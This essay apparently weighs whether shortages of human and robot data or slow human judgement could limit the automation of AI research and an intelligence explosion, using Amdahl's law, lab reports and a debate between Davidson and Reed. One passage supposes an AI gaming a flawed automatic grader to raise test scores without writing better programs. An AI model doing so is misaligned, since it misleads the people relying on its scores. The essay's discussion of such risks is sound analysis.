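Companies spend much more on researchers and experiments than on individual pieces of human data, and researching data is different from paying people to produce it. A researcher who invents a better filter improves a dataset of billions of pages without reading most of them. Better AI has also made RL environments easier to build, so better environments don't necessarily take more hours of human work. Labellers often need good general judgement rather than more expertise than the model, and skills a model learns in one field can carry over to others. Anthropic,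 for example, doesn't appear to have hired large numbers of mathematicians or security experts as labellers, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

A limit of $100 million a year would still buy about 77 million human preference judgements at $1.30 each, more than fifty times the number Meta collected for Llama 2, or 50,000 tasks in RL environments at $2,000 each. Human data could therefore still be essential, even if spending beyond this amount brings limited gains, as the estimate implies.

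Experiments comparing human and AI labels, such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *RLTHF*, partly support this view. They suggest that developers can't easily replace the most useful human judgements but can do without many of the others. The limit would probably matter most in fields where few people are qualified to judge the work, because their time costs more and weaker judges can't replace them.

### Mathematics and robotics

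Another way to judge the importance of human data is to compare fields that depend on it to different degrees, such as mathematics, where software can check many answers, and robotics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch revised the tier in between, so the tests weren't identical, but the improvement is still very large.

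Robots have improved more slowly at handling objects, and AgiBot's GE-Act 2.0 still failed more than half the time on tasks it hadn't practised. We would expect this if having to collect data in real time slowed robotics.

But mathematics and robotics differ in many other ways. AI companies have put far more money into language models. Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter was about as large as the estimated investment in the whole robotics industry in 2026. Robots also need better hands, touch sensors and motors, which more data can't provide, and their mistakes during practice can cause damage. The tests aren't comparable either, since those in mathematics measure answers to difficult problems, while those in robotics measure movements that most people find easy.

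Mathematics also started with a large stock of human data. Models learned from centuries of proofs and textbooks before they began practising on problems that software could check. The comparison is therefore between a field with plenty of existing data and one that has to produce most of its own, as well as between automatic checking and human judgement.

Persuasion helps distinguish between these two explanations. Software can't check whether an argument has persuaded someone, yet general language models given only a prompt are more persuasive than champion debaters. AI can therefore improve quickly at a skill even when only people can measure success, provided that existing text already covers most of that skill.

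Comparing two robotics skills, walking and handling objects, controls for some differences other than data. Both skills need motors and sensors, and the same companies often work on both. Simulation can replace nearly all the real-world data for walking, but not for handling. The comparison is imperfect because hands are harder to build than legs, but the difference in data is probably part of the reason handling has lagged behind.

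## How far can one slow step hold back the rest of the research?

A shortage of data has probably slowed the development of robots that handle objects, but it need not slow the rest of AI research. Whether it does depends on how much of the research has to wait for the data, and on whether researchers can find ways to avoid the wait.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the gain from speeding up part of a job. If nobody can shorten a fraction f of the elapsed time and everything else runs s times faster, then

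speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 spent waiting for human raters, and AI makes the other 90 days of work a hundred times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. If the wait had been 2 of the 100 days, the project would run about 34 times faster. However much AI speeds up the other work, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/f, where f is the fraction of the original time spent waiting. That limit is 10 in the first case and 50 in the second.

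Amdahl's law also limits how much a project gains from speeding up a single stage. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses AI in hardware design, gives the example of a hypothetical project that spends 20% of its time generating designs. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast generator would raise this to 1.25.

These calculations assume that the slow steps keep the same length, that all the steps happen one after another, and that nothing can replace a slow step. None of these assumptions quite holds in a real laboratory.

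### Shortening, overlapping and avoiding the wait

Slow steps can shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which each 1% improvement in technology cuts the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ were 0.5, a fourfold improvement would halve that share. Under Amdahl's law, cutting f, the share of work that can't be sped up, from 10% to 5% doubles the maximum speedup from 10x to 20x.

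Bottlenecks can also grow. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so software can do some of the reviewing but not yet all of it.

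In the 100-day project, doing the software work during the ten-day wait would cut the total only from 10.9 days to 10. Gathering the ratings before the project starts would cut it to 0.9 days and give the full hundredfold speed-up. Evidence can be gathered in advance only if it doesn't depend on a model the laboratory has yet to build.

A laboratory can also run more projects while it waits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, a 1988 argument that extra processors can be used to do more work in the same time. A laboratory that started one project a day would still wait about 11 days for each, but after the first it would finish one every day. It would need enough raters for ten projects at once, and no project could build on the results of unfinished ones.

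Finally, researchers can turn to questions that don't need the slow evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an accidental test of how easily a laboratory can switch to other work. In August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, but we can't tell whether the replacement experiments were as useful as the ones they displaced.

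### A formula for partial substitutes

Economists describe inputs that can partly replace each other with the formula

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Y is research output, K is the slow input (such as hours of human judgement) and L is software labour, all set to 1 today. The weight a reflects how much the slow input matters at today's levels. The lower ρ is, the harder it is for software labour to make up for a shortage of the slow input.

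If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, and output approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). The table shows what happens when a is 0.1.

| ρ | Output with 2 times the software labour | Output with 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.75 | 3.2 | About 3 |
| −1 | 1.82 | 9.2 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 1.84 | 28 | 100 |
| 0 | 1.87 | 63 | None |

At ρ = −1 the formula is Amdahl's law, with a in place of f, so Amdahl's law is not the worst case. It assumes the raters are free whenever a project needs them, so faster software can bring them more projects. If they already work all day, faster software only lengthens the queue, and output hardly rises. The same is true of a fleet of robots that already runs around the clock.

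The ceiling is also proportional to K, so doubling the supply of the slow input doubles the ceiling. A laboratory can do this by hiring more raters, unless each experiment has to wait for the result of the previous one.

### Why nobody knows ρ

Published models often assume a value for ρ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses ρ = 0 to combine thinking with physical labour and equipment in research across the whole economy. It gives thinking an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. A hundred times as much thinking would then produce about 25 times as much research effort (100^0.7), with no ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes instead that research tasks are complements (ρ < 0), which would create a ceiling if the tasks left to people did not shrink.

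*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the formula to research computing and researchers' labour. Extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips if ρ is above zero, but the shortage eventually limits progress if ρ is below zero. We couldn't infer ρ for robot data or human judgement from its value for chips, because researchers may find some of these inputs easier to economise on than others.

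Past growth tells us little about ρ if a laboratory's inputs grew together, because under the formula, doubling both K and L doubles output whatever ρ is. To estimate ρ, economists need cases in which software labour grew much faster than the slow input, and those have only recently begun to appear.

Even then, the early evidence will look much the same for very different values. In the table, doubling software labour raises output by 75% to 87%, although the ceilings range from about 3 to no limit. A study would have to measure research output to within a few percentage points to tell these cases apart. That precision is unrealistic because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

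ρ also depends on how long researchers have to adapt. If a laboratory lost all its human raters on a Monday, many projects would stop that week. Given a year, it could build automatic graders for some of them and drop others. An estimate from a short interruption would therefore probably make the slow input look harder to replace than it is.

### Which slow steps stand in the way of better AI researchers?

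A slow step can delay one kind of AI for years without delaying the automation of AI research. Robot data is the clearest example. Poor robot data delays useful robots, but an AI system doing research can read, write code and run experiments on chips without a robot body. People can keep installing the chips in the meantime. Anthropic expects capable robots to follow soon after AI that can improve itself.

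Human judgement of research quality matters much more. The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 spent relatively little time on high-level planning, but it was crucial to their projects and among the hardest parts to automate. Amdahl's law explains why such a small task can become important. Anthropic describes a future in which people set direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and AI does the rest. If people still needed 9% of the original project time to set direction, research could become at most about 11 times faster. If they needed 1%, the limit would be 100 times.

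AI models are getting better at these decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before the researcher took an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

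Data may be part of the reason. Forethought points out that there is plenty of data on coding but much less that shows good research taste, so developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. But an AI developer, unlike a company that wants to automate nursing, employs the people it needs to record and can watch its models fail at the real work. It can also test many research ideas by running them, so it waits for chips rather than for someone's opinion. The hardest human step to remove is judging work that has no clear test, including much of the evidence about whether a model is safe.

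Randomised trials with people take months, but a developer can build a better artificial researcher without running one. Trials would delay that work only if the company or a government required the results before the next model was trained or used. Safety decisions can cause such delays. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it made its research environments more secure and improved its monitoring. A required trial could stop the same work for much longer.

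Research progress depends partly on deployment, since an AI research assistant improves when its developer can see how people use it. But those people can be the developer's own staff. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. It could see which tasks succeeded and when a researcher had to step in, without releasing anything to the public. Public release still matters indirectly, because customers help pay for the chips.

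Data-efficient learning could weaken the remaining limits, as Forethought's Tom Davidson argues, but developers would first have to invent it.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own reports show large gains on particular tasks and much smaller ones overall. In its November follow-up to its September report, OpenAI stresses that its agents' abilities are uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The article puts the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

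Both of those jobs are done on computers, so better agents could do them without waiting for a robot or a volunteer. The weak result therefore reflects the limits of current software rather than a slow step.

Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

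A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a more positive account. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. Both accounts could be right. AI may have helped greatly with parts of the work without speeding up the whole, or its contribution may have grown after the October report. But an interview is weaker evidence of a change in pace than the report's finding, which rests on an assessment of the whole research process.

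Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thought somewhat too high. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research had doubled in speed. Amdahl's law shows how a large gain in coding can produce a much smaller one overall. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project runs only 1.8 times faster.

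In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and computing power to matter more as other limits disappear. Anthropic names human code review, research judgement and computing power as limits in its account. Both companies treat people as a limit, but they mean their own staff, who review the work and decide what to do next. Neither lists robot data, preference labels or study participants.

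That is some evidence that outside data isn't the main constraint on their research today, but it isn't strong. Both companies mostly measured code, experiments and the work of coding agents, and a team waiting three weeks for new human ratings wouldn't stand out in those figures. A laboratory could estimate f directly by recording how many days each project spends waiting for chips, for colleagues and for people outside the company, though it would still have to guess at ρ.

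## Could more data-efficient learning remove the need for real-world data?

AI that learned as efficiently as people do would need far fewer robot recordings, expert examples and human ratings for each new skill. It would still need some data, and some results would still take months to appear. Nobody has built such a system. In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that automated researchers could build one, and that a data shortage would therefore slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

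### Davidson's argument

Davidson expects AI progress to pass through three phases. Developers first scale up today's methods until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which automated researchers improve AI software very rapidly while the number of chips stays roughly constant. Companies then put the resulting AI to work throughout the economy. His argument about data has four steps:

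1. Automated researchers will find a way of learning that needs no more data than a person does.
2. That way of learning will also work outside the fields in which they developed it.
3. Developers can record enough real-world examples of most jobs within months.
4. Data shortages will therefore lengthen each stage of progress, but each stage can still be shorter than the one before.

Such efficient learning is possible, since people do it. Davidson suggests four routes to it: better algorithms for training from scratch, better synthetic data, a new approach, and better in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from its prompt without any change to its parameters. He thinks in-context learning is likely to work, but only if models can keep their working notes as internal "thoughts" instead of words. He is less sure about training from scratch, because it is unclear how much its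 sample efficiency has improved.

The table gives his estimates for each phase.

| Phase | Data that could run short | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Quantity, quality and coverage | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Quality and coverage | Probably takes less than twice as long |
| Use across the economy | Coverage | AI automates most work in competitive industries within a year |

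Quantity drops out in the second phase because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

### The paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling

Davidson describes two obstacles that would slow the explosion. One is the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote, which use it in different ways. The original paper alone would have taught them much less. When automated researchers invent something equally important, no such material will exist. They can write a paper about it, but a model that needs many varied examples won't learn much from one paper. AI could therefore be worse than people at using its own inventions, even if it matched them at using earlier techniques. To prevent this, developers would have to generate many examples or improve the learning method, and either would take time.

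The "human-quality ceiling" is the level of the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things people have built. Developers can get closer to this level by filtering web pages, paying former bankers to build financial models, and turning existing software into practice tasks. To go beyond it, AI would have to make better examples from scratch because there would be none to copy. It could do this, for instance, by thinking for a long time about each answer and then training the next model to produce equally good answers quickly.

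Davidson expects this to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. This argument is most convincing in mathematics, where software can verify a proof that no person could have written, and less convincing where the checks are incomplete. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. An AI that used such a grader to make its own training data could get higher scores without writing better programs.

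Davidson argues that neither obstacle prevents acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would take four months to get somewhat beyond human level and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps took 50% longer, they would last six months and six weeks, and the second would still be much quicker.

This conclusion depends on the delay staying in proportion. Suppose three steps would take eight, four and two months with no shortage of data.

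| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Every step waits three extra months | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A fixed three-month wait allows some acceleration, but no step can be shorter than the wait, as Amdahl's law implies. If the handicap doubles at each step, progress doesn't accelerate at all. The paradigm tax could grow in this way for a while, since each new technique would have less in common with the techniques people have written about. Davidson expects the tax to disappear once AI can master a technique from a few write-ups.

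He also accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if computing power stopped growing, which could prevent acceleration. He counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than data. Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. For small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier estimate put overall progress at 22,000-fold.

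### Could data delay the first automated researchers?

Davidson's main argument starts from the point when AI can do AI research, which he concedes data shortages might significantly delay. The delay depends on how well models can apply what they practise in RL environments to other tasks. So far this ability seems limited, so most parts of a researcher's job may need their own practice data.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning. Data companies recruit separately for work as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

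An earlier essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this approach makes little sense if developers are close to building a human-like learner. But Patel has since given a good commercial reason for it. A developer pays to teach a skill once and can then use it in billions of sessions. The same reasoning applies to research skills. A company could automate its own research by brute force, then have the resulting AI look for a more efficient way to learn.

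Reed doubts that even this first step would be quick. He told Transformer that research depends on skills people learn from experience, and that much of this know-how exists only in their heads. He imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add several years.

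The example fits chip factories better than AI software, because a software explosion could run on existing chips and an AI developer can record its own staff. Reed's objection is stronger for research judgement, since it can take months to find out whether pursuing one idea over another was a good decision.

A reader of the newsletter version of Forethought's essay commented that its argument may be circular, because good judgement about new techniques may require learning from few examples. AI might then need human-like sample efficiency before it could start the explosion that Davidson expects to produce that efficiency. Davidson suggests that AI could compensate by running many copies, thinking for longer and checking its work constantly, while people kept doing the parts of the research with the least data. That could be enough to start the explosion, but people would still be involved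 in the decisions that are hardest to speed up.

### How large is the gap?

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even the largest K2 model, which trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, used about 75,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood.

In response to the objection that evolution gave humans a head start, Patel argues that the human genome is far too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model, because it contains about 3 gigabytes of information while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have supplied a good way of learning. If he is right, a compact set of instructions can produce a very efficient learner, which supports Davidson's view.

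People also learn from sights and sounds, and Patel says counting these would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people develop the same general intelligence with much less of this input.

Making models bigger can't close the gap either, at least under the best-known scaling law. It predicts a model's error as

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Suppose a developer has chosen N and D to get the lowest error for a given amount of computing. An infinitely large model could reach the same error with less data, but only by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten and concludes that people must learn in a different way.

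Children's vocabularies suggest one difference. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In simplified form, the model he fitted is

ability = baseline + κ × ln(age),

and the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to exp(ability). If each word a child hears always counts for the same amount, κ is 1, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age would multiply the odds by at least 1,500. For small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was close to 1.

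Children therefore seem to get better at learning as they go, while these models don't. Frank suggests that children's memories improve and that they use words they already know to work out new ones. The estimates rely on parents' reports of what children say, so some of the increase may come from children getting better at speaking.

In other comparisons, the result depends on the skill. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on the language that individual families' children heard. More of this data clearly improved the models' grammar, but improved their handling of meaning and their world knowledge much less. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that models levelled off at about 75% on binding, the rules for what a word such as "himself" can refer to, even with 100 million words of training data. Children reach 90% by age six.

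### Is AI learning from less data than before?

Patel's experiment *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that much of the past gain in efficiency came from better data, though Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. A method that reaches the same performance with less computing doesn't necessarily learn more from a fixed set of examples.

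Direct measurements of sample efficiency are more encouraging. A 2021 study cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that sample efficiency in game-playing doubled every 5 to 18 months. At that pace, closing a 75,000-fold gap would take about 16 doublings, or roughly 7 to 24 years. Language may not follow the same trend as games, but this gives a rough idea of how many years of progress an intelligence explosion would have to compress.

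For language models, most of the clear gains are recent. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited computing. If they repeated the text too often, the model began to memorise it and did worse on new text. To prevent this, they used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages large parameter values. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimate that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match this combination. In a test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

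In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The ensemble had 18 billion parameters, about 3,600 times as many as the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give for that amount of data.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier recipe for training on 100 million tokens got worse beyond about 10¹⁹ operations. The recipe's lowest error was 3.35, about the uncertainty of choosing among 28.5 equally likely next tokens. With ensembling and better training settings, the error fell below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations, equivalent to choosing among fewer than 24.6 tokens.

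So sample efficiency can improve quickly when researchers work on it. However, closing a 75,000-fold gap would take almost five tenfold gains in a row. Regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage memorising) and ensembling are also old techniques, so the recent gains may partly come from researchers returning to methods they had neglected while text was plentiful.

These methods also use much more computing to compensate for having less data. This is worthwhile while computing for pretraining grows fourfold a year and web text grows only 3%, the rates that Kim and colleagues cite. The extra computing would be harder to get in Davidson's explosion, where the supply of chips barely grows and automated researchers also need them for experiments.

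### Do learning methods transfer?

A model trained on chess can't play Go well, but Davidson argues that the method used to train it can still work for Go. He gives three examples. AlphaZero's learning algorithm worked for both games. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for survival on the savanna, yet people use it to study string theory.

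AlphaZero is the weakest support for his conclusion. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and the program could easily practise for millions of games. AlphaZero shows that the same method can learn both games, but not that it can do so from little data.

The Transformer is used in a wider range of fields, including for physical tasks. But robot developers who use it still need demonstrations, often thousands of hours of them. Robotics has no equivalent of the large stock of text that made the Transformer so successful with language.

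Human learning is the best example of learning that is both efficient and general. But evolution tested it on real bodies in the physical world over a very long time, and people only later applied it to abstract problems. Davidson's argument requires transfer in the opposite direction, from digital problems to physical ones. He replies that AI companies have an advantage over evolution, which never aimed for transfer. They can develop a method on coding and mathematics, test it on accounting software and unfamiliar video games, and revise it until it works on all of them. They could then check it on a few real-world tasks.

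Experiments support the idea that learning rules can transfer between digital fields. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a program that used only toy problems to invent a learning rule that had some success on Atari video games. Google DeepMind later had a program discover a rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then tested the rule without further adjustment on two new sets of game-like environments. DeepMind reports that the rules discovered in this project match or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks.

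*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* describes Dreamer, a learning algorithm designed to work in different fields without anyone adjusting its settings. The paper notes that moving ordinary reinforcement learning from video games to robots takes substantial expertise and computing. Even within language modelling, Baron and colleagues found that the best settings changed greatly with model size and the number of passes through the text. A method may therefore transfer in principle but still need many trials in each new field.

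Reed argues that researchers in a data centre couldn't judge which learning algorithm was best without testing the candidates on real problems. Davidson allows for some real tasks, and testing takes much less data than training. GE-Act 2.0's study of 100 robot tasks took about 270 robot-hours, so one check on physical skills could take only days with enough robots. But if early methods fail, each new attempt will need its own check.

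### Recording every job

Reed's most basic objection is that greater efficiency can't help when there is no data. For most jobs, there are written descriptions and advice, but few records of someone doing the work step by step. Coding is an exception, because the finished code is text. He compares learning other jobs from today's text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Davidson agrees that the data is missing and proposes recording it. Recording 1,000 people for four months in each job would supply about 670,000 working hours per job. Reed guesses that teaching today's models to code without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, at least 15,000 times as much. Davidson's plan is therefore plausible only if more data-efficient AI is developed first.

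With such a learner, the number of people would be manageable. Recording 1,000 jobs would take a million workers, compared with the 600,000 that JD.com hopes to recruit for its robot data. Some roles would take longer because only one person in an organisation does them, and the AI would have to shadow that person.

Companies may still refuse to share their data. Davidson expects exclusive deals to win many of them over, but such deals would slow learning by keeping each firm's data separate. He also gives an example in which payment fails. Suppose Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm can take $4 of that because it holds the data the AI company still lacks. That leaves $1 for the two sellers, who used to earn $2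 between them. Even if all three agree to sell, at least one will get $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out.

Davidson thinks competition will eventually break such a deadlock, because firms without AI will struggle once a rival has it. Competition is less likely to influence a public hospital or a government department. Reed expects the owners of data to have much more power than they realise, and suggests that AI companies might respond by running businesses themselves, which would give them their own data but require them to build the businesses first.

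### What efficient learning cannot shorten

A perfect learner could need fewer demonstrations, ratings and experts for each skill, but it would still have to wait for the results of slow processes. Davidson's recordings would each last at most four months, too short to show how a decision turned out a year later. Old records can fill part of this gap where they exist, as in medicine. Transformer suggests that results for a new drug to slow ageing could take 60 years, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that such experiments would cause delays.

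Some information doesn't exist until people act. Reed argues that nobody can simulate how customers will respond to a new product, because customers haven't yet formed the preferences that would determine their response. An efficient learner could adapt within days of the launch, but it would still need to observe real customers.

Learning from fewer examples also doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to prove that a product is safe. The rule of three requires the same number of uses without a failure, however many examples the model learned from.

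Getting consent also takes time. Recording a therapist's sessions requires the patients' permission, even if a learner needs data from only one therapist. Davidson doubts privacy law will be a major obstacle, since companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, but he expects it to cause delays in heavily regulated industries.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The amount of human data needed per skill is a better test of the two views than total spending on it. Spending could rise under either view, because more efficient learning might lead developers to teach AI many more jobs. If Davidson is right, the number of experts needed per profession should fall from the hundreds Patel describes to a handful as automated researchers improve learning. Evidence that each new profession still takes hundreds of experts after AI does most AI research would favour Patel.

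Developers could also repeat the recent data-efficiency experiments with trillions of tokens. Reducing the data needed by a factor of ten or more at that scale, without a huge increase in computing, would make Davidson's first step much more plausible. If the reduction shrinks as the amount of text grows, the small experiments were misleading.

Researchers could measure the paradigm tax by giving a model a few papers on a technique invented after its training data ends, then comparing its work with that of human researchers who read the same papers. If the model needed thousands of extra examples to match the humans, the tax would still apply.

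Researchers need robots to test whether learning methods developed on software tasks transfer to physical ones. If a method developed entirely on software tasks cut the demonstrations a robot needs from 100 to five, with few changes to its settings, that would be strong evidence for Davidson's view. If engineers had to spend months adapting it to each kind of robot, Reed's prediction of slow, repeated rounds would look more plausible.

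The first attempt to record a whole profession will test Davidson's and Reed's timetables. Davidson allows four months for the recording, while Reed expects the first round to fail. A project still collecting new kinds of recordings after two years would therefore support Reed, provided that its AI could already learn other skills as efficiently as a person.
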